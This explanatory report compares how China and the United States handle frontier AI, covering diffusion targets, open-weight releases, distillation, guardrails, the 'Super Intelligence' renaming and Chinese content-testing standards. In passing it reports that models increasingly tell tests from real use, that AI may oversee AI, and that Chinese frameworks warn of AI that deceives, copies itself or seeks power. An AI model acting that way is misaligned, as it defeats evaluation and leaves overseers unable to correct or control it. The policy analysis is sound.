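# How China and the United States approach frontier AI risk: diffusion, guardrails and trust in commitments

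## Background: frontier models, diffusion and guardrails

Most of the companies that build the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models are in China and the United States, and both governments now discuss the technology's dangers as well as its benefits. China's government mainly wants to spread AI through industry and public services under state supervision. The US government wants American companies to keep their lead in the strongest models, and during 2026 it also became interested in limiting those models. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a line for alerting each other to serious incidents. The agreement's value depends on whether they mean the same thing by "AI risk" and whether either could trust the other to keep its commitments.

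### Models, chips and copies

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question in chemistry. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a survey by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the Chinese-convened World Internet Conference, defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no threshold of size or computing power, so a model can drop out of the class just because better ones appear. A well-known example is Mythos, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic withheld it from the public because it judged the model too destabilising for cybersecurity, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a published exchange among China specialists.

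Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run such models, and most of it comes from advanced chips. It requires large sums. The Stargate project of OpenAI, another American developer, involves pledges of $500 billion over four years, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). This review of the science, which more than 100 experts helped to write, also describes how developers now use compute after training, by letting a model work through intermediate steps before it answers. A country short of chips therefore has trouble both building strong models and serving them to many users. Because chips are physical goods that cross borders, they are a natural target for export controls, which are government limits on selling or supplying listed goods and services abroad.

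What a model has learned is stored in its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. Companies in both countries have done this, including China's DeepSeek with R1 and the American company OpenAI with gpt-oss in August 2025. People often call these models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reserves that term for fuller releases, since most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and the training process.

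A company can release a closed model's weights whenever it likes, but it can't recall copies that other people have already downloaded. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the developer of a hosted model can watch for suspicious use, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or withdraw the model, but can do none of this with a downloaded copy. The new owner can remove the safety mechanisms without the developer knowing. The same paper also describes substantial benefits of open weights, which let people run a model privately, adapt it to languages that big companies neglect, audit it independently and avoid depending on a handful of suppliers.

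Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. DeepSeek openly distilled its own R1 model in January 2025, training several smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with R1. Distillation doesn't require the original model's weights, so a developer with ordinary paid access to a rival's service can collect answers in bulk and train on them. The diplomatic dispute starts with this practice. One ChinaFile contributor argues that Chinese laboratories depend to some degree on American models as sources for distillation. Chinese laboratories are months behind American ones, though the number of months is disputed.

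### Diffusion and guardrails

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use across firms, public services and households. It is distinct from capability. A modest model that checks invoices in thousands of offices has diffused more widely than Mythos, which was extremely capable but had hardly diffused. Diffusion also varies between countries. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that more than 50% of people used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

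ChinaFile recounts a court case from the Chinese city of Hangzhou that shows what diffusion looks like in a single workplace. A man worked as a quality-control supervisor for a large language model (the type of AI behind chatbots). After a system upgrade, his employer argued that AI could now do much of his job, offered him a lower-paid one, and dismissed him when he refused. The court found the dismissal illegal and ordered compensation.

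Guardrails are the tests, access limits, safeguards and rules meant to stop a model from causing serious harm. Companies set some of them, such as Anthropic's limits on who may use Mythos, and governments set others. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to a model 30 days before its release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The arrangement is voluntary, which makes it a weaker guardrail than a law with penalties would be.

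### Four kinds of danger

Officials in both countries use "AI risk" as if it were one thing. It helps to pull apart four.

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. A model may supply skill that the attacker lacks. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Open weights increase the risk. In OpenAI's pre-release tests, gpt-oss scored within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model on practical questions about biological risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites this result alongside comparable scores for Chinese open-weight models.

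Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, and it can happen without anyone intending harm. The evidence is more indirect than for misuse, and Qiao and colleagues concede that researchers poorly understand what could trigger it. There is still reason for concern, because Bengio and colleagues found that models now distinguish a test from real use more often, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it used to be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also reports that developers now hand major parts of their safety work and oversight to AI systems, which may share the faults of the systems they check.

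Military accident or escalation covers cases where armed forces act on a machine's error, or where one side misreads what the other side's automated systems are doing. For example, warning software might report a missile launch that never happened during a crisis, when there are only minutes to decide. Two of the broadest surveys of 2026 are little help on this risk. Qiao and colleagues call military uses important but exclude them from their study, and Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with no separate chapter on war. This gap is awkward because one contributor to ChinaFile regards military applications, still largely unrealised, as the area where the two countries are most truly racing each other.

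Social or political harm is the broadest of the four categories. It includes job losses, large amounts of false information, unhealthy dependence on chatbots and damage to political order. "Damage to political order" is vague, since it can cover both deceiving voters and embarrassing a government.

The four dangers overlap. A state that uses AI to break into another state's power grid is misusing a model, and it may also be starting a military crisis. The distinctions are still useful because the remedies differ. Screening customers can reduce misuse, but it doesn't help with a system that its own developer can't stop. A telephone line between two capitals may calm a military scare, but it won't help a clerk who has been laid off. Governments rank the four dangers differently, and so do specialists. One ChinaFile contributor pictures a pyramid with biological weapons and autonomous AI at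 the tip, where talks between the two countries concentrate. Jobs, inequality and mental health are at the base, and the contributor suspects these may matter most in the long run.

### Who decides

| Country | Body | Its part in AI policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | State Council | The cabinet, under the premier. It issues national programmes, including AI Plus, which aims to bring AI into industry, consumption, public services and government |
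| China | National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | The planning agency. It drafts the five-year plans and coordinates the work of ministries and provinces on programmes such as AI Plus |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | The internet regulator. It polices online content and data, and requires security reviews of many public chatbots |
| China | Ministry of Commerce | It runs China's own export controls and takes part in trade talks with Washington |
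| China | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | It speaks for China on AI abroad and led the delegation to the first official AI talks with the US, in Geneva in 2024 |
| US | White House | The president directs agencies through executive orders, with advice from the science adviser, Michael Kratsios |
| US | Treasury | Under Secretary Scott Bessent, it has taken a leading part in talks with China on AI |
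| US | Department of Commerce | It licenses exports of advanced chips. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models |
| US | Congress | It passes laws, sets budgets and can write a president's policy into statute or override it |

The Chinese Communist Party stands above all five of the Chinese bodies, and the Cyberspace Administration is also a Party office. The United States has a newer group that spans departments, the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced in October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Bessent and Vice President JD Vance (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

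The Chinese and American offices don't correspond closely. No American agency does what the Cyberspace Administration of China does. It is also unclear which officials should negotiate with each other. One ChinaFile contributor partly blames the thin results of the Geneva talks on a Chinese delegation led by diplomats without technical expertise, and in 2026 the US gave much of the preparatory work to its Treasury secretary. The legal footing differs too. A US president can issue an executive order quickly, and a successor can cancel it just as quickly. Only Congress can make rules that are harder to undo. Its members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but bills have no legal force until they are enacted.

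### What American officials mean by "super intelligence"

In US government texts from late 2026, "Super Intelligence" (SI) is a new name for all AI, not just extraordinarily powerful machines.

Trump floated renaming artificial intelligence at the UN General Assembly in September. He then let his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). On 29 September he signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies need not rewrite older regulations and contracts. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, stresses that the order doesn't change the law, so for now "Super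 Intelligence" means whatever federal statute already defines as AI. Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition.

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* defines AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This definition is broad enough to include a spam filter, so it covers systems far simpler than frontier models.

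Researchers and companies had already been using nearly the same term, "superintelligence", normally written as one word, for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities. Within days of the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in that sense (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). A newcomer who read their bill alongside the order might mistakenly conclude that Congress was debating a ban on everything the White House was promoting, including spam filters.

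Agencies have not fully switched from "AI" to "Super Intelligence" either. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that calls an initiative its flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor has told state agencies to keep saying "AI". Documents from before the renaming order, including the June order on early access to models, also use "AI", so a search for either term alone will miss relevant documents.

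After the September summit, the White House said that both countries had agreed to use the new name, and it described a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Nothing in the term limits the channel to the escape of a superhuman machine, though someone who takes the words in their older sense would expect that limit. It is safer to read "SI" as "AI" in official American texts, and to keep "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people.

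### The same words, and whether they bind

Agreeing on what counts as an "incident" is harder than agreeing on a name for the technology. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear what kind of event would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Qiao and colleagues use a broad definition, under which an AI incident is any event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to consequences such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. That would include a chatbot helping a swindler empty a bank account. If one government had that in mind and the other was thinking of an AI agent out of control in a power grid, both could honour the agreement as they understood it and still feel cheated.

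According to one ChinaFile contributor, critics of the talks say that Beijing has a long record of dissembling in military communication and arms control, and that it will use talks on AI as a cover for complaints about export controls. The contributor concedes that this may be true but notes that the two countries issued a joint statement in 2024 about keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Chinese officials also have reason to doubt American commitments, because US policy has changed quickly and could change again. The Trump administration came into office in 2025 opposed to restraints on American AI developers, and by the following June it was asking them for early access to their models.

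Trust matters less when a government can verify that the other side is keeping its promises. Satellites can count missile silos, for example, but an AI model is a file on a server, and an outsider can't readily see how a company trained it, who has used it or whether someone has taken a copy outside the company. Verification is therefore much harder for AI than for most weapons, and with less verification, each government has to rely more on the other's record of keeping promises.

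## China's case for spreading AI through the economy

Outsiders can better judge Chinese promises about AI if they know what China's government wants from the technology. The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, gave the fullest official answer in August 2025, when it issued "opinions" on AI Plus. These opinions are instructions to every provincial government and ministry. They call for "broad and deep integration" of AI with six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation.

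Chinese policymakers write partly in Marxist terms and expect AI to drive "revolutionary leaps for productive forces". The economic worries behind the policy are more ordinary. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, adopted in March 2026 and available in English as EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, acknowledges weak demand, pressure on jobs and incomes, and new problems from demographic change. The planners want output per worker to grow faster than the economy as a whole, and robots to take on work that is dangerous or short of staff.

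### What the targets count

The State Council aims for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminal devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Smart terminals include internet-connected cars, AI-equipped phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables. An agent is software that carries out tasks for a user with some independence.

The State Council gave no denominator for its 70% and 90% targets, which could refer to households, firms or devices sold in a year. They are not a promise that 70% of firms will use AI, or that AI will do 70% of anyone's work. The choice of denominator matters a lot. Phone makers now build AI features into new handsets, so a rate that counted devices would rise as people replaced their old phones, even if no factory changed how it worked. A rate that counted firms relying on agents every day would be far harder to raise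 to 90%.

The five-year plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics. His count appears in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a written exchange among specialists published at Stanford. Chapter 12 of the plan covers the supply of compute, algorithms and data, chapter 13 the use of AI across the economy and government, and chapter 14 rules and international cooperation.

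Even so, none of the plan's 20 headline indicators is an AI adoption rate. The closest is the share of GDP that comes from core digital industries, which planners expect to rise from 10.5% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030. They labelled that indicator "anticipatory", meaning that the government expects the result and tries to steer towards it. They reserved "binding", the strictest label, for matters such as grain capacity and air quality. AI Plus has national targets and much official attention, but no binding targets.

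### From the cabinet to the factory

The NDRC, the planning agency, coordinates AI Plus, but the State Council told regions and ministries to adapt the programme to their own conditions. Ministries then write plans with measurable targets for their sectors.

In January 2026 eight government bodies published an early sector plan, for manufacturing. Officials will select 1,000 "benchmark enterprises" for other firms to copy, according to *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The energy sector has its own plan, also translated by CSET, with goals for 2027. In September 2026 the industry ministry added a plan for software. By 2028 it wants more than 20,000 major software companies to be using AI coding tools and development platforms, and it wants 100 benchmark applications built on agents, according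 to *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026). These targets can't be added together to get the cabinet's 70% or 90%, because they count different things, such as benchmark enterprises in manufacturing and companies using certain tools in software.

The Chinese state can also be the first customer for new products, a role most companies would rather leave to others. The State Council told officials to use public funding and procurement to support AI, and the five-year plan includes more government purchasing of domestic innovations and better support for buyers of the first unit, batch or version of a new product. State-owned firms are obvious candidates to buy first, and the agency that supervises them is one of the eight bodies behind the manufacturing plan.

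Managers at state firms have reason to hesitate, though, because they may have to account for lost public money if an AI trial fails. This is probably why the State Council asked for more tolerance of failed trials and better ways to evaluate state investment in AI.

State buyers can also spend badly. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China notes in the DigiChina exchange that cloud utilisation is about 28% in China and roughly 60% in the United States. She attributes the gap to years of state firms and government agencies running software on their own premises. As a result, many small data centres compete for the same limited supply of AI chips.

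Compute is the next obstacle, especially for small companies. The planners want the government to buy and lease computing services, and they want to lower prices for small and medium-sized firms. They are also building a national network to send work to underused data centres. Schaefer attributes this effort to American export controls. China can do little to speed up its chip engineering by decree, so it is trying to waste less of the hardware it already has.

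Firms can then try an application at a pilot base, which pools compute, models and data for one industry. China has set up more than 30 national bases, according to *China Focus* (2026) from the state news agency Xinhua. In the eastern city of Jinan, the company Inspur Yunzhou is building one for industrial software and plans 20 demonstration projects. The bases are meant to turn one firm's tested solution into a standard that other firms can adopt cheaply.

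Pilot areas can solve legal problems as well. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, gives the example of driverless taxis. Chinese regulators first allowed trials inside bounded zones, then worked out rules on liability, insurance and technical standards. Zhang writes in the DigiChina exchange that robotaxis now operate in more than 20 Chinese cities, while American authorities have permitted commercial service in only six, even though US companies began experimenting years earlier.

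### One city's numbers

Chongqing, a province-level municipality in south-west China, shows how a local government responds to a national target. In July 2026 the city published its *15th Five-Year Plan for AI Development* (2026), which has 13 indicators. The most informative are listed below.

| Indicator | 2025 | Target for 2030 | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adoption rate of smart terminals, agents and similar applications | Blank | 90% | Anticipatory |
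| AI compute the city can allocate (PFLOPS) | 30,000 | 150,000 | Anticipatory |
| High-quality datasets | 85 | 5,000 | Anticipatory |
| Broad "AI Plus" application scenarios | 30 | 200 | Anticipatory |
| AI companies | 392 | 1,000 | Anticipatory |
| Output of core "intelligent economy" industries | Blank | 250 billion yuan | Anticipatory |
| Model outputs that pass a content check | Blank | At least 90% | Binding |

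(A PFLOPS, or petaflops, is a million billion calculations per second.)

Chongqing adopted the national target for AI adoption unchanged. Officials there can report progress towards the city's goal of a fivefold increase in compute, but they have no published baseline for measuring progress on adoption. The city describes most of its targets as guidance. The only two binding ones cover the share of model outputs that pass a content check and the share of illegal material in training data.

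To reach the targets, the city offers companies vouchers towards the cost of renting compute to train or run models. It will explore similar vouchers for tokens, the small chunks of text that AI services use to bill customers. It will also draw extra computing power from Hami in Xinjiang, more than a thousand kilometres away. It already plans a national pilot base in recruitment and other human-resources services. One-person companies that rely on AI can get cheaper rent and free desks.

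The city also wants AI used in 50 "future factories", 50 schools, 30 hospitals, 15 care homes for the elderly and five farms. In a municipality of roughly 30 million people, these are showcases. The real test of diffusion is whether other factories and hospitals follow, and the plan sets no numerical target for that.

Chinese officials also plan to spread AI through the parts of the state that supervise society. Under "safety governance", Chongqing plans AI tools for police casework, handling petitions and risk analysis of "key individuals", a term Chinese police use for people they watch closely. The State Council's opinions also include public security and the policing of online information.

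### Why open weights suit the policy

China's government promotes open models as part of AI Plus. The State Council wants universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and academics' evaluations, and it wants projects with international influence. In practice, much of this "open source" consists of open-weight models.

Open-weight models suit a diffusion policy because a manufacturer can run them on site, keeping its production data in-house, without paying the developer for each use. This also suits state firms and agencies that already prefer to keep their computing on site. Chongqing wants specialised models for cars, electronics, new materials and consumer finance, along with tools for shrinking large models to fit on devices. Developers can do this work far more cheaply if they start from a strong model that someone else has trained.

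Open weights also help a country that is short of chips, because once one company has trained a model, thousands of others can build on it without repeating the training. In the ChinaFile exchange, the editors suggest that Chinese firms are making up for weaker chips partly through such releases. A foreign supplier also can't switch off a model that a Chinese factory has already downloaded, which matters to a government that wants control over its AI inputs.

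Even so, Chinese developers may not publish their best models forever. Chorzempa points out that the five-year plan leaves companies such as Alibaba free to keep more of their work closed. A company that has to recover large training costs may well do that, and the government would then have to choose between spreading AI cheaply and protecting the profits of its leading companies.

Free models also solve only part of the problem, because months of engineering may still be needed before a steelworks can rely on one. Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center, said in November 2026 that the main obstacles to large-scale use in manufacturing lie outside the models. He named strict requirements for data and reliability, the variety of production settings, and cost, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

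### A shared good abroad

China makes a similar offer to other countries. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, it published a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan on topics including digital infrastructure, cross-border open-source communities, safety, and help for developing countries. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation there. A month later, the State Council wrote in its AI Plus opinions that China should treat AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity".

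Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. Published model weights fit that description quite well, but the chips and electricity needed to run them don't, which limits what a poor country can do with a free model.

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Eight more joined soon afterwards. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists 16 members from Asia (counting Russia), 13 from Africa, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Europe in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). They include Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa, but not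 the United States. By November the NDRC put the number of founding members at 38.

WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. Its first priority is to build members' ability to use AI through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It will also match countries that need AI systems with those that can supply them, and support the work of the United Nations. President Xi Jinping called WAICO China's answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the launch conference and said that a handful of countries or companies could not be left to govern AI.

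In his speech there, Xi also objected to "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI, according to Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026). China has long made this complaint, and US export controls are an obvious target. In its diplomatic case, China contrasts its sharing of AI models with US restrictions on chips.

Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training opportunities over five years, according to China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026), which is only about 1,000 a year for all of them together. The NDRC and other departments issued a broader action plan the same day. It covers eight areas, including more inclusive computing services and wider sharing of open-source AI, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026). The free models probably matter more to most countries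 than the training places.

China also has a commercial motive for spreading AI abroad. Chongqing's plan includes support for local companies that sell whole smart-city systems, factory parks and logistics networks in Belt and Road countries, the states in China's overseas infrastructure programme. A government that trains its engineers on Chinese models and buys Chinese systems may also end up with Chinese technical standards. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will lead in practice to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards. The commercial and development motives can both be genuine, since the same sale may give a ministry in Laos a useful tool it couldn't otherwise afford and a company in Chongqing a customer for 20 years.

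### The argument from history

The best argument for putting diffusion first comes from an American political scientist, Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) examines why some industrial revolutions changed which country was strongest. Ding argues that the larger gains come from spreading general-purpose technologies such as electricity, not from dominating new industries early and collecting the profits, which is a common explanation. General-purpose technologies raise productivity only after many different industries have learned to use them, which takes decades. The country that gains most is the one that spreads the technology most widely, even if others invented it or led the most glamorous industries.

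He tests this on three periods. In the first industrial revolution, France had excellent scientists, but Britain pulled ahead as machinery spread through many trades, helped by a large supply of mechanics who could install and adapt it. In the late 19th century, Germany led in chemicals, the most science-based industry of the time, but the United States became the leading economic power after spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. In the 1980s, many observers expected Japan to overtake the United States because of its strength in consumer electronics and memory chips. Japan never caught up, as American firms used computers across more of the economy.

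Ding attributes the pattern to skills. Universities and technical schools in the successful country trained a broad base of ordinary engineers who applied new inventions to everyday production, and elite scientists mattered less than one would expect.

If Ding is right, a country can trail by some months at the frontier and still gain more from AI, as long as its factories, hospitals and offices use the technology better. The State Council's opinions don't mention him, but they fit his theory closely because they stress AI training for all workers and service companies that install AI for others.

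His theory is less encouraging about China's chances. Ding has argued elsewhere that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. Schaefer's cloud figures support this, since Chinese organisations have also been slow to adopt that earlier technology. Ben Murphy, who edits translations of Chinese policy at CSET, adds in the DigiChina exchange that a much larger share of research breakthroughs happens in state universities and institutes in China than in America. Those researchers often have weak links to the companies that could use their work. AI Plus makes sense as an attempt to fix this weakness, so it isn't evidence that China is already good at spreading technology.

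Three cases are also a small sample. Electric dynamos couldn't help design their successors, but AI now does a growing share of AI research. If that makes a lead at the frontier grow quickly, being second could be a bigger disadvantage than it was in 1900.

Chinese officials also make a security argument for spreading AI. In the five-year plan, they treat development and security as conditions for each other and write of winning "strategic initiative in fierce international competition". This reflects a lesson that Chinese leaders have long drawn from the foreign invasions of the 19th and 20th centuries, which they sum up as "the backward get beaten". On this view, slow development is itself a danger. A country that adopts AI too cautiously keeps people working in dangerous mines, leaves rural clinics without good diagnostic help and becomes more dependent on rivals who moved faster.

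I think this is a serious claim about risk, and American officials also make a version of it. But it doesn't settle how fast to go, because some people at home lose out when adoption is rapid. In Beijing, an arbitration commission rejected a company's claim that replacement by AI was a "major change in objective circumstances", a ground for ending a contract. The commission treated the replacement as the company's own choice, according to ChinaFile. This ruling and the Hangzhou dismissal case make it more expensive for employers to replace staff, and may slow adoption that saves money by cutting jobs.

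### Real use and reported use

Targets of this kind encourage box-ticking. If a high adoption rate helps a local official's career, the easiest way to raise it is to count more things as adoption. For example, a hospital could count as an adopter because it bought an AI agent, even if its staff work as before.

Schaefer describes how local governments in China raced to build data centres to meet regional and national targets, often without considering the power supply or whether anyone needed the computing. The AI numbers seem open to the same target-chasing. Xinhua reported that in late 2026 the NDRC put the "overall penetration rate" of AI in key industries above 80%. Without a definition, a reader can't tell whether a plant with one AI camera counts the same as a plant that runs on agents.

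Chinese officials and advisers are aware of the danger. The State Council asked for "tangible results", and the five-year plan gives the central government more say over where data centres go. Zhu Keli, who heads a Chinese economic research institute, warned in the same Xinhua report against adopting AI in education, healthcare and public administration just to follow the trend. He expects the first large gains in mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics, where firms can measure their savings. Because the targets are "anticipatory", officials won't be punished for missing them and so have somewhat less reason to fake the numbers.

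Some of the use is real. At a factory in Nanjing owned by the telecoms company ZTE, more than 80 AI agents schedule where and when materials move. One of them moves parts for the next day's orders closer to the production lines overnight. The distance covered each month in collecting materials fell from more than 400,000 metres to about 160,000, a company vice-president says in Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026). The figure is the company's own and covers one task in one plant, but unlike a penetration rate, it measures work done.

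A stronger reply is that China's state-backed solar deployment went far beyond nominal compliance. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University notes in the DigiChina exchange that China added 55 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2021 and 315 gigawatts in 2025, and that its clean-energy targets have tended to be too low. The comparison is limited because an AI agent's output, unlike a solar panel's, isn't metered. Chongqing's government intends to build a statistical system for the "intelligent economy" and to review its plan halfway through. If its statisticians record costs, output and staffing as well as installations, local officials will find it much harder to pass off a purchase as a change in how people work.

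## How China's government describes and regulates AI dangers

The only binding targets in Chongqing's AI plan concern unacceptable content. National policy has similar priorities. China's government strictly regulates what AI services may show the public, but its warnings about AI escaping human control appear mostly in nonbinding guidance for companies.

Chinese officials describe their approach as "coordinating development and security". Xi compares AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and Xinhua's *Strengthen Risk Awareness, Ensure Safety and Control* (2026) says China doesn't intend safety measures to hold back AI development. In American debates, people often cite safety as a reason to go slower, but that argument carries less weight with Chinese officials because they see slow development as a danger too.

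Development and security aren't quite equal in the government's formula. The government's most detailed account of AI dangers comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) promises to give equal weight to development and security but, in the same sentence, calls innovation the "first priority".

### What "security" covers

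The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", as Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, a newsletter from an American think tank. The word can therefore cover a faulty robotaxi, a stolen database or a threat to Party rule.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, showed how wide the term is by listing six risks in an essay published on 13 September 2026. JRJ's *China's Minister of State Security: AI Development Brings Six Risks and Challenges* (2026) summarises them. The first was the risk to political security. Chen wrote that hostile forces use faked recordings and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and stir up social conflict. According to Lee, Chen worried that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and set off unrest.

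Chen's second risk was cyberattacks. He named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that attackers can now find and combine software flaws automatically. His third was leaks, both through foreign spies who collect data with AI tools and through Chinese users who type sensitive material into foreign chatbots. His fourth was technological dependence, which he blamed on countries that restrict exports and keep their technology closed in the name of national security. He ended with strains on social governance, such as biased algorithms and unclear responsibility for automated decisions, and with changes in warfare.

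Loss of control wasn't one of Chen's six headings. His remedies, in Lee's account, were stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology. He didn't propose slowing down.

TC260's list of AI safety risks includes technological dependence and foreign export controls, which can cut off supplies of chips and software. The controls appear in the same chapter as poisoned training data and models that make things up. By Beijing's definition, a Chinese negotiator can therefore raise American chip controls as a safety issue in a meeting about AI safety. American negotiators who want to discuss risks such as biological weapons might well consider chip controls a separate subject.

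### The rules for public services

China's main AI rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. The measures cover companies whose services generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate banned content, such as incitement to overthrow the state. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service.

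A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before launch. In practice, this covers most general chatbots. The developer submits an application form, its own safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The provincial office reviews the file before the national office does. A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model goes through a lighter local procedure.

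TC260 spelled out the tests in a technical document in February 2024, which became the basis of a national standard that took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document has a list of 31 risks, starting with violations of core socialist values and continuing with discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. Developers check both what goes into a model and what comes out:

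- People inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- The developer keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- From a set of at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse, it must refuse at least 95%.
- From another set of at least 500 questions that it ought to answer, it may refuse no more than 5%.

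The last test stops a developer from passing the others with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything Chinese or political. The 90% threshold matches one of Chongqing's two binding targets, so the city seems to have turned a national testing standard into a goal for local officials.

These tests are of little use against the most extreme dangers. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable for tactless remarks, but it would be far too high for instructions on making a pathogen. The 2024 document tells providers to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for models that help make biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for these risks.

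The measures also exempt companies and institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public. This helps research and industrial adoption, but a laboratory could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months before it had to register anything. An autonomous model could cause harm during that time.

The labelling rules, in force since September 2025, are also binding. Providers must put a visible or audible label on many kinds of AI-generated content and write a hidden one into the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users what they find. A provider can supply an unlabelled version to a user who asks for it and accepts responsibility, but must keep a record for at least six months. These rules make deception harder, which helps people avoid fraud and the state trace political rumours.

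The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and has a higher legal rank than the other rules. Xinhua describes the amendment as bringing AI into China's cybersecurity legislation. The law's new article on AI mainly directs the state to support research, training data and computing infrastructure, improve ethical standards, and strengthen risk monitoring and supervision. The article doesn't require a company to prove that a frontier model is safe before training or releasing it.

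China still has no general AI law. On 3 November 2026 the NDRC, the planning agency, said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the Chinese news outlet ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Such standards could bring training and internal testing under supervision, but the announcement itself creates no duties.

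Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, has suggested what such rules might contain. In *Accelerate the Building of a Safe and Controllable AI Development System*, an essay for the Party newspaper People's Daily, Zhang (2026) proposes safety assessments, continuous monitoring and controlled market entry for high-risk applications, with lighter rules for the rest. He also wants audit trails and a human able to step in when a high-risk system fails. The essay sets out his own proposals and is not a draft law.

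### Advice on extreme risks

TC260 publishes its AI Safety Governance Framework each September under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration. Version 1.0, published in 2024, said it could not rule out a future AI that obtained resources on its own, copied itself, became self-aware and sought power, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

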